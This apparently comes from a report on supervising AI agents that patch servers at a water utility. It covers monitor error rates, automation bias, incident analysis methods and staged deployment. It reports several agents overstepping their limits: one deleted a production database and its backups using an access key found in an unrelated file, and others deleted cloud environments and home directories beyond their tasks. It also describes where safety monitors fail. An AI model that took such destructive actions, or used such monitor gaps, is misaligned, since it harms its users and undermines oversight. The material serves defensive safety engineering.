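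Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured rates for a two-stage monitor. A fast filter flags anything that looks suspicious, then a model reasons about the flagged actions and decides whether to block them. The table applies these rates to the utility's 2,000 actions.

| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Harmful actions caught | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Harmful actions missed |
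|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 1% | 95% | 22 | 9% | One every 10 days |
| Example with more false alarms | 5% | 95% | 102 | 2% | One every 10 days |
| Claude Code, fast filter only | 8.5% | 93.4% | 172 | 1% | One every 8 days |
| Claude Code, both stages | 0.4% | 83% | 10 | 17% | One every 3 days |

The reasoning stage removes most false alarms, but it also lets a larger number of harmful actions through. Anthropic measured the catch rate on only 52 real cases, so the full monitor's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The miss rate also varies with the type of action. The same monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The utility would therefore need to test its monitor on the kinds of action its own agents take.

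How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds a safer way to do the job. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This works well for programming, where a false alarm may lead to only one retry. If the monitor blocks the utility's actuator, the engineer should probably hear about it at once, because a delayed patch leaves a server vulnerable and a second attempt could do damage.

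### What a monitoring model can miss

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. One user had asked an agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change. The monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history, which the user had not mentioned. A monitor at the utility could similarly treat a request to "get the servers up to date" as approval to install updates. A rule that checks for the engineer's recorded approval would avoid this mistake.

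The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The explanations might lead it to a bad decision, and it performed worse in tests when it could read both. Without them, however, the monitor can't always determine whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up.

Anthropic also runs the monitor whenever an agent delegates work. The orchestrator's instructions appear where a subagent would normally see a user's request, so every task looks authorised to the subagent. Checking the handoff catches unauthorised tasks while the user's own request is still visible, and so serves the same purpose as checking each call against that request.

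A monitor may also share blind spots with the agent it watches, especially if both run on the same model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that recent models are becoming harder to monitor. The utility should therefore retest its monitor whenever it changes the model behind an agent, even if the monitor stays the same.

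### When approval becomes routine

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) explains why people struggle to supervise reliable machines in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but then ask people to watch the machine and handle whatever it can't. People can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. They also lose skills they no longer practise, although they need those skills most when the automation fails. An engineer who has not prepared a patch for two years may struggle to recognise a bad one.

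Experiments confirm that people check less when a machine is helping them. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that pointed out important events. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, most students followed it even though their instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less well when they have other work to do, as someone approving an agent's requests usually does.

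Users of the programming agent Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were harmful.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's block rate did not change.

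The testers also added very little to the monitor. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code. An engineer responsible for real servers would probably be more careful, so 13.6% is not a good estimate of the share of bad patches the utility's engineer would catch. The decline during a session is more relevant, because repeated requests tire even an engineer who is responsible for the result.

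Data from actual use also favour the monitor. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the monitor. But users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include the utility's installations.

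### Approving every step or only some

People who use a coding agent a lot tend to stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, and therefore argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action.

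The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and many interruptions have nothing to do with danger. For example, 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching an agent also provides little protection against actions that take effect within a second, such as emailing a password.

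Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would leave far fewer requests to review. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls its customers' agents make are irreversible. If the same share applied to the utility's 2,000 actions, the engineer would have 16 a day to approve. Spending ten minutes on each of those would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, while spending 30 seconds on each of the 2,000 would take almost 17 hours. However, a language model made the estimate from individual calls, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so the utility's share could be quite different.

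Irreversibility is also too narrow a criterion for security. Someone can restore a firewall rule in seconds, but an intruder may already have used the opening. A bad patch is usually reversible if the utility has a copy of the disk, but only once someone notices the problem. The utility therefore needs to consider how much harm an action could do before anyone reverses it:

| Action | Can the utility reverse it? | Suitable check |
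|---|---|---|
| Reading a notice | It changes nothing | Keep a record |
| Editing a draft patch | Yes, from an earlier version | Test the result |
| Installing a patch on an office server | Usually, from a copy of the disk | Mechanical rules and the engineer's approval |
| Opening a port in the firewall | Yes, but an intruder may get in first | The engineer's approval |
| Deleting logs | Not without a backup | Hold the request until a person has reviewed it |
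| Changing a pump controller | Some effects may be permanent | Always refuse |

The engineer could also approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests for single actions. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that they read plans more carefully. Approving a plan protects the utility only if the agents then follow it. The approval should therefore name the patch, the servers and the time, and ordinary software should block anything else.

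### Who decides what needs approval

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and having system designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide when an action needs approval. An agent that rates a firewall change as harmless will probably also rate it as not needing approval.

The agent can still ask for approval more often than the rules require. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. These questions usefully supplement the required approvals, but the agent may ask unnecessary questions and fail to ask important ones.

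At the utility, a second person should have to agree before anyone removes an action from the list that needs approval, so that someone tired of approval requests can't switch them off alone. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands skip approval, and many of these rules allowed almost any command.

The utility installs about 40 patches a month, or roughly two per working day, so its engineer has time to examine each one properly. The engineer also needs the authority to refuse a patch without justifying every delay.

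To test these approvals, the utility could occasionally send the engineer a request with a deliberate fault, such as a server that isn't on the list, and make sure the software never carries it out. At three such requests a month, 30 correct refusals in a row would take ten months, and the engineer could still be missing almost 10% of faulty requests. The utility would learn much sooner from a single wrong approval that it needs to change the request form or the engineer's workload.

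## Accidents in deployed systems and how to analyse them

Between December 2025 and July 2026, AI agents reportedly deleted the software environment behind a cloud service, a company's entire database and most of an investor's personal files. None of the three deletions required a second person's approval. The companies and users disagreed about whether to blame the agent, the person who ran it or the system that gave it access. Safety engineers have argued over similar accidents for decades, and their methods could help the water utility find such problems before its agents install anything.

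### The Kiro agent at Amazon Web Services

Kiro is a programming agent made by Amazon. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing division, let it make changes to a system that customers use. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour interruption followed.

Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. Such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, these engineers did not need it. The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in only one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

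Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the newspaper's sources, who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The accounts of a second incident also conflict. Amazon says the claim that this incident affected AWS is entirely false, but it had told the newspaper only that the incident did not affect a "customer facing" service.

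The broad role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what the agent did, and the company has not published its internal report. According to The Decoder, Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a programming agent from the company Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy used for testing. According to PocketOS's founder, the agent deleted the production database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

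According to Crane, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access key and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting production storage and did not require confirmation. Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the database, so the deletion, which took about nine seconds, erased both.

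A key limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion, and a backup stored elsewhere would have made it much less serious. The disruption lasted 30 hours, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.

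Crane blames Railway, the AI industry's marketing and Cursor's agent. He also stresses that the agent "confessed" in writing. The agent's statement is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its action whether or not it is true.

### The Codex subagent

On 10 July 2026, the AI investor Matt Shumer had an agent in OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, clean up a project directory. A subagent assigned to review the work got the value of the HOME variable wrong and ran a command to delete his home directory, which holds all his personal files. By the time Shumer stopped it, most of the files were gone, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026). The reviewing subagent arguably didn't need permission to delete anything.

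Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that the model tries to point HOME at a temporary directory, then mistakenly deletes the real home directory. He called this an "honest mistake" and said it happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox (a restricted area that limits which files an agent can reach) and no automatic review.

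Xu and colleagues put more weight on authorization, because a request to clean up one directory did not cover the rest of the computer. They also note that OpenAI had warned in its documentation that the model could take destructive actions a task did not call for. In August, OpenAI changed Codex to check the target of a deletion before deleting it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

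The problem affects more than one company. In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac because it had added the symbol for the home directory to the end of a deletion command (Willison, 2025).

### An outage without AI agents

A far larger AWS outage, in October 2025, involved ordinary automation. AWS traces it to the software that maintained the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in its Northern Virginia region. One program wrote plans for the addresses, and several copies of another program applied them. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but ran so late that it overwrote a newer plan. A second copy then deleted the old plan during a routine clean-up, which removed every address for the service. The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers did it by hand.

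Both copies needed permission to change live addresses. The system should also have had either a check, at the moment of the change, that the plan was still current, or a rule against removing the last address. The outage lasted 15 hours and disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, among others, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. AWS blames the timing bug, but one could equally blame the dependence of so many services on one region.

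The comparison suggests that the size of a loss depends more on what the software can reach than on whether it contains AI. Kiro's deletion affected one service in one region, while a timing bug in a conventional program affected companies around the world.

### Why press reports don't give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the number of uses. Suppose ten users lost files to Codex. If users had run 10,000 comparable sessions, the rate would be one in 1,000, but if they had run 10 million, it would be one in a million. Neither OpenAI's "handful of reports" nor the press coverage gives the number of sessions.

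The count of failures is unreliable too. The AI Incident Database lists four articles about Shumer's case, and OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) also draws on news coverage, so a tally of articles would include some accidents several times. Other accidents never become public. The Kiro case became public because four unnamed people spoke to a newspaper.

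The same objection applies to reassuring statements. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish how many changes agents and engineers had each made, or how many of those caused harm. The cases do show that certain accidents are possible, so even without a failure rate, the utility can check whether any of its access keys can delete both a database and its backups.

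### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, meaning that the effects spread before anyone can intervene. Small faults will eventually combine in a way nobody planned for, and adding a safety device can create new combinations.

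In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) makes a similar argument about agents that repair live systems. Hochstein predicts that these agents will fix many problems, but that one will eventually attempt a repair that makes things worse. Engineers will then have to understand both the original fault and the agent's changes, possibly while the agent is still making more. Hochstein doesn't offer a case where this has happened.

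Perrow's theory fits the October outage better than the Kiro case. He distinguished between accidents caused by unexpected interactions and the more common kind, in which one part fails in a foreseeable way. In the Kiro case, the overly broad role and missing approval were foreseeable problems, and the damage stayed within one service. His warning about safety devices still applies to the remedy, since each new monitor or reviewing agent is another part that can interact unexpectedly with the rest.

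Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that ran complex and dangerous operations with few serious accidents. They found that these high-reliability organisations investigate small errors, train constantly, have people check one another's work, and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision in an emergency.

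From this point of view, AWS already had the right practice, a second person's approval, but did not apply it when an agent did the work. The small outage was a warning that did little damage. Amazon says it reviews incidents whether or not they affect customers, which is the sort of habit these researchers recommend. But its review process is more than two decades old and did not prevent this accident. The research also has a selection problem, because an organisation with a good record may have been lucky. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the history of US nuclear weapons and found many close calls behind an apparently excellent record. He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better.

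Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a controller that gives commands to a process, receives feedback and keeps a model of the process's state. An accident happens when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, which can occur even if every part works as specified. In one of the handbook's examples, the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded, which was normal. The software interpreted the signals as touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. It had met its requirements, which did not mention the false signals.

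In the Kiro case, the engineer had the wrong model of the system because the role allowed more than anyone expected and no feedback corrected the mistake. Kiro could delete a production environment, and no control enforced the rule requiring a second person's approval. In Leveson's approach, whether the cause was "user error" or "AI error" matters less than why the controls allowed either one to cause an outage.

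The theory leads to specific requirements, which makes it the most useful of the three for designing the utility's system. But it is broad enough that almost any accident looks like a failure of control in hindsight, so its success in explaining past accidents is not strong evidence that it will predict new ones.

### Starting from components: failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method, an analyst lists every component, the ways it could fail, the causes and the effects on the whole system. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the analyst scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detection, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number from 1 to 125. In the usual scoring, a high detection score means the failure is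 hard to detect.

With invented scores, part of the utility's analysis might look like this:

| Component | Failure | Severity | Probability | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Passes on a superseded notice | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |
| Actuator | Reports success after a failed installation | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| Actuator | Changes a pump controller | 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |

Risk rankings that multiply severity by probability can place the most severe failures low because they are unlikely. In Sulaman and colleagues' analysis of a car's collision-avoidance system, an attacker posing as a measuring device had the highest severity score but a risk priority number of only 15, while some faults that left the driver without a warning scored 18. Multiplying by probability is especially doubtful for attacks because they don't happen at random.

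FMEA can also miss accidents in which no component fails. Suppose the engineer approves a patch for a listed office server on Monday. On Tuesday, the network team connects the server to the pump controls. On Wednesday, the actuator installs the patch as approved, and the restart stops a pump. All three did their jobs correctly, so a list of component failures doesn't naturally lead to this case, though a good analyst might think of it anyway.

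### Starting from control: STPA for "install patch"

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. Its four steps are to define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them.

A loss is an outcome the utility wants to avoid. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component or a cause in a hazard, because that would narrow the search too early.

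The utility might list three losses:

- L1: The utility cannot supply safe water.
- L2: An intruder gains access to its systems or data.
- L3: Staff lose data or a server they need.

It might then list four hazards:

- H1: A server stays vulnerable after the patching deadline (L1, L2).
- H2: A server runs software that nobody approved for it (L1, L2, L3).
- H3: A patch changes or interrupts something on the control network (L1).
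- H4: A server is broken or half-patched, with no copy to restore (L3).

Each hazard becomes a constraint when the analyst reverses it. For example, H2 becomes "every server runs only software approved for it".

The control structure shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back:

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Engineer | Set deadlines and approval rules | Overdue patches, incident reports |
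| Engineer | Orchestrator | Approve, refuse or stop an installation | Test results, list of changes |
| Orchestrator | Actuator | Request an installation | The actuator's report |
| Actuator | Office servers | Install patch, restart | Version number, error messages |

A command in this table is not necessarily obeyed. For example, the engineer can refuse an installation, but the actuator may still have the rights to carry it out. The table also shows that the engineer receives no direct feedback from the servers and depends on what the agents report.

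The analyst then considers four ways a command can be unsafe: a controller doesn't give it when needed, gives it when it would cause a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. For each one, the analyst looks for causes and writes a requirement.

| Kind | Unsafe "install patch" command | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The actuator doesn't install an approved patch before the deadline (H1) | The orchestrator left the server out of the plan | A separate program reads the version on every server and tells the engineer what is missing |
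| Given when unsafe | The actuator installs a patch without approval (H2) | A handoff left out the engineer's condition | Software outside the agents refuses any patch, server or time not in the engineer's approval |
| Given when unsafe | The actuator patches a server that has joined the control network (H3) | The server list was out of date | The network team must remove the actuator's rights before connecting a server to the pumps |
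| Wrong time or order | Installation starts before the disk copy is complete (H4) | The orchestrator mistook "copy started" for "copy finished" | Software checks that the copy is complete and readable before it allows the installation |
| Stopped too soon | A timeout interrupts the installation (H4) | The limit was shorter than a normal installation | Software checks the server's state before anyone retries, and restores the copy if necessary |
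| Continued too long | The actuator moves on to more servers after a patch breaks the first (H4) | The engineer's stop command arrived late | The actuator waits until each server passes a health check before starting the next |

A safe command can also fail to arrive, and an engineer worn down by requests may approve the wrong patch. The analysis therefore has to include the messages and the approval process as well as the agents.

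The late stop command shows why the analysis should include timing. If it takes 30 minutes to notice a problem and 10 to decide what to do, an actuator that patches a server every five minutes will patch eight more before it stops. With the health check, it would not start on a second server. A stop command would have been too late for the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, where only preventing or delaying the deletion could have helped.

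In the case of the moved server, STPA also gave the network team a step to complete before it connects a server to the pumps, even though nobody on that team gives commands to the agents.

### CAST: working backwards from an accident

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies the same ideas to an accident that has already happened. The investigator collects the facts, draws the control structure as it was at the time and asks why each controller's actions seemed reasonable. The investigator then looks for problems that affected several controllers, such as poor communication or a gradual loosening of rules. The investigation ends with recommendations and a way to check that people carry them out.

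MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns against looking for a single root cause. That search usually leads to blaming an operator or a technical fault, and similar accidents keep happening because the underlying process doesn't change. Hindsight also misleads investigators, since the danger of an access key is obvious once an agent has used it to delete a database.

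For PocketOS, the public facts answer only some of the questions that CAST would ask:

| Controller | What it did | What an investigator would still ask |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Treated a credential problem as a reason to delete storage | Which instructions or tool results made deletion look like a solution? |
| PocketOS | Left a powerful key where the agent could find it | Did anyone there know what the key permitted? |
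| Railway | Accepted the key for deletion and kept backups on the same volume | Why did its deletion delay not cover this request? |
| Cursor | Supplied the agent and its safeguards | Which safeguard should have stopped the request, and had anyone tested it? |

Saying that "the agent went rogue" would not answer any of these questions. Replacing the model might make such a deletion less likely, but any other agent or employee who found the key could still delete everything.

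A CAST analysis requires access to people and records. An outsider can't complete one for Kiro because Amazon has not explained how the role became so broad or how long it had been that way. The utility should therefore decide in advance which logs, prompts, permissions and approvals to keep, so that an investigator can reconstruct what information each agent had when it acted.

### STPA applied to AI agents

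Researchers have started to use STPA on agents, mostly on hypothetical systems. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled an imaginary AI company that has an agent writing code for internal use and already has sandboxes, monitoring and human review. Using STPA, they still found that a safety team could shut down the agent too late because the team's decision procedure was slow or the warning arrived late.

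Researchers combined System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with two related methods. The first looks for gaps in an organisation's published plans. Using it on AI companies' frameworks, they found that someone had authority to expand an agent's deployment, but nobody was named with authority to restrict it. The second looks at how normal variation can add up to a hazard. One team's policies shape the developer's standards, the agent's limits, the code review and the monitoring, so small, reasonable relaxations of those policies can weaken all four safeguards together, much like a common-cause failure.

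Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they could not confirm that any of these problems occur in practice. They used language models to suggest many of the scenarios. They acknowledged that other analysts would probably have drawn different control structures and found different hazards. They declined to rank the hazards because they had no data on how often each one occurs.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) started from hazards and derived rules that software can enforce. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room. It then reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. The agent has permission to read the calendar and to send emails, so the hazard comes from combining the two.

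They asked what each affected person values, defined losses in terms of those values, and derived two requirements. Notices must not contain private details, and when it moves a meeting, the agent must notify everyone attending. Software outside the agent would block some data flows, require others, allow safe ones and ask the user about the rest. They checked the design with Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found a leak without the data-flow rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules.

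This test used a simplified model, not a working agent, and the guarantee depends on correct labels. If nobody marks the appointment's title as private, the rule will not block it.

Systems with several agents are harder to analyse. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) provides prompts to help analysts find AI-related causes, but it concentrates on a single control loop and does not yet fully cover multiple agents. The utility could supplement it with *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), which starts from six ways in which groups of agents fail, including reinforcing one another's errors and making wrong assumptions about what the others know. An analysis of failure modes can therefore cover interactions too, if the analyst treats the group as something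 that can fail.

AI can also carry out the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that does this, treating the language model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The analysis produced 21 principles for the tool's output and 8 for the system around it. A group of models also ran the tool on its own design, which is a sensible test but can't reveal a hazard that all the models overlook.

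### What STPA finds and what it misses

Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, in much less time. Some official guidance now recommends STPA. However, Leveson developed it, and independent comparisons are less favourable.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports an experiment in which 21 students analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. They found more safety requirements with STPA than with FMEA or fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back through combinations of failures. But STPA took longer, though experienced analysts might work faster, and the students found it no easier to use. Teikari's Finnish review of methods for nuclear control systems reports that, in some systems,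 STPA found faults that older methods had missed.

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on the collision-avoidance system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, but only 13 were the same. STPA therefore missed eight hazards that FMEA found, which contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything older methods do. The comparison covered only one system, and some of the difference may come from the analysts rather than the methods.

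None of these comparisons involved AI agents or measured whether STPA reduces accidents. A longer list of requirements is useful only if the extra ones matter and someone enforces them.

The overlap between two lists can also suggest how many hazards both methods missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If one method finds *a* hazards, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

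*N* ≈ *ab*/*m*

For the collision-avoidance system, this formula gives 21 × 22 / 13, or about 36 hazards in total. The two methods together found 30, so about six hazards may be on neither list. The formula assumes that the methods miss hazards independently. If some hazards are hard for both to find, the true total is higher.

The utility could have one person analyse the installation process with FMEA and another analyse it with STPA, without seeing each other's work. If their lists of hazards had few items in common, both lists would probably be far from complete, and the actuator should not yet have access to real servers.

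## Staged deployment and the evidence for each stage

The water utility can widen its agents' authority in steps and ask for stronger evidence before each one. Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, propose this for agents that map disaster damage from satellite images. An agent starts with test questions, then replays past emergencies, then works alongside analysts during live ones without releasing anything. Its maps then go through normal quality control, and finally it may do a few low-risk jobs alone. It moves up only when it meets a standard the emergency service has set, and moves back down if it fails.

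One paper that examined twelve benchmark studies argues that good test scores are not enough for AI mapping agents, because a wrong map can send rescuers to the wrong place. Only one of the twelve studies repeated its runs, and only three included questions that the data could not answer. In one of those three, Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model on solvable tasks but rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while o4-mini rejected 90%. The paper concludes that current evidence supports using these agents only as assistants.

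### Five stages at the utility

The utility's version could have five stages. The numbers are invented.

| Stage | What the agents may do | Evidence that opens it | Event that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Patch copies of servers, using notices from the past two years | A written definition of failure and a hazard analysis | An agent reaches something outside the test network |
| Running beside people | Read new notices and propose patches while staff do the real work | A replay of 960 old patches in which the agents approve no harmful one | An agent attempts a forbidden action, or misses a vulnerable server that staff found |
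| Reversible actions with approval | Install a patch on an office server after the engineer agrees | Three months of proposals in which staff can explain every disagreement, and a successful restoration from a disk copy | An installation without approval or on the wrong server, or a failed restoration |
| Reversible actions without approval | Install routine patches on ten print servers | 300 approved installations in a row without a failure, and an engineer who refused the faulty requests planted as tests | A harmful patch on any server, or a change of model |
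| Irreversible actions | Erase old disk copies, in batches that the engineer has approved | A separate argument for this one action, and proof that software blocks every other deletion | Any deletion outside the approved batch |

When a stage closes, the agents return to an earlier one until someone has found the cause of the closure. The agents cannot access the pump controllers at any stage.

Different actions can be at different stages of deployment. In *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), an agent earns authority separately for each skill, so the utility's reader could work unsupervised while its actuator still needs approval. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) also varies authority by environment. An agent can change a development system freely, but it needs approval to change a live one and can never delete anything there.

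Replaying old patches can quickly cover two years' work, or 960 patches at 40 a month. If the replay produced no harmful approvals, the 3/*n* rule would put their rate below about 0.3%. But the model may have learned in training which old patches caused trouble, and the engineers' past decisions may have been wrong. Running the model alongside engineers on new patches avoids the training problem because nobody knows yet how those patches will turn out. This still can't show how the actuator handles a lost confirmation, because the actuator isn't installing anything.

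The 300 clean installations would take seven and a half months and be evidence of a failure rate below 1%. An agent that fails once in 1,000 installations has a 26% chance of failing this test. After a failure, the utility should restart the count only once it has found and fixed the cause. If it restarted without a fix, an agent that fails 1% of the time would also pass eventually, after about 1,900 installations on average, or four years.

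Weber and Taneja make promotion harder than demotion. An agent moves up only if it meets the standard and a person records their agreement, but it moves down automatically when its work gets worse. Their main measure is how often people correct the agent. They acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean that reviewers have stopped checking, and recommend planting errors to test this. Their formula for promotion requires fewer corrections than the agent needed three periods earlier, so an agent that never needed correcting could never move up. Their small trial did not test the promotion rules.

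### Four levels of failure

Staff can't apply any of these tests until they agree on what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues begin their reliability programme with a failure definition, the operating conditions and the evidence, then sort failures into four levels:

- **Component:** the reader's model misstates a version number, or its search returns an old notice.
- **Operating loop:** the orchestrator trusts an outdated server list, or keeps retrying when it should ask for help.
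- **Conduct:** the actuator installs a patch that nobody approved.
- **Network and governance:** three testers that share a model approve the same bad patch, or no one is responsible for answering alarms.

One incident can involve failures at several levels. If a handoff leaves out the engineer's condition and the actuator then installs the patch, there are failures at both the conduct and network levels. Training the actuator's model to be more careful would not fix the handoff.

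### Accelerated testing and the repair loop

Random tests seldom produce the conditions behind the worst failures, so Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates on those conditions. Testers can run more tasks, make the inputs harder or make the environment less reliable. The utility could run a year's patches in one night on copies of its servers, plant false version numbers in the notices, and cut connections halfway through an installation. Paduraru and colleagues propose an automated search for small disturbances that make the agents break a rule. Engineers could replay each disturbance after a repair to check that it no longer causes the failure.

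Accelerated tests are weaker evidence for agents than for hardware. A manufacturer can heat a component to age it faster, then use known physics to estimate its life at normal temperatures. No similar formula converts a failure rate on planted notices into a failure rate on real ones. The tests can still show how the system fails and whether its safeguards detect and contain the damage.

Once the agents run on real servers, Pan and colleagues want operators to measure how long it takes to detect and contain a failure, and what share of unsafe actions the safeguards stop before they take effect. The response should match the severity, ranging from extra logging, to pausing the agent or asking a person, to cutting the agent off from the network.

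The last part of the programme is a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Staff record each failure with its severity and the system version, find the cause, make a repair and compare the failure rate before and after. A new prompt or a narrower permission counts as a repair, as does retraining the model. The comparison can mislead if staff make repairs only after bad months, because an unusually bad month is likely to be followed by a better one even without a repair.

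The programme combines established methods, but Pan and colleagues have not tested it on agents. Their worked examples involve driverless cars and image recognition. They describe the controls they recommend for agents as sound practice, but say that nobody has measured how these controls affect reliability in deployment.

### Incident rates and measures of use

Like press reports of accidents, the utility's own failure counts give no failure rate without a measure of use.

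Pan and colleagues illustrate this with California's records of driverless-car tests from December 2017 to November 2019. A "disengagement" is any exit from self-driving mode.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | No |
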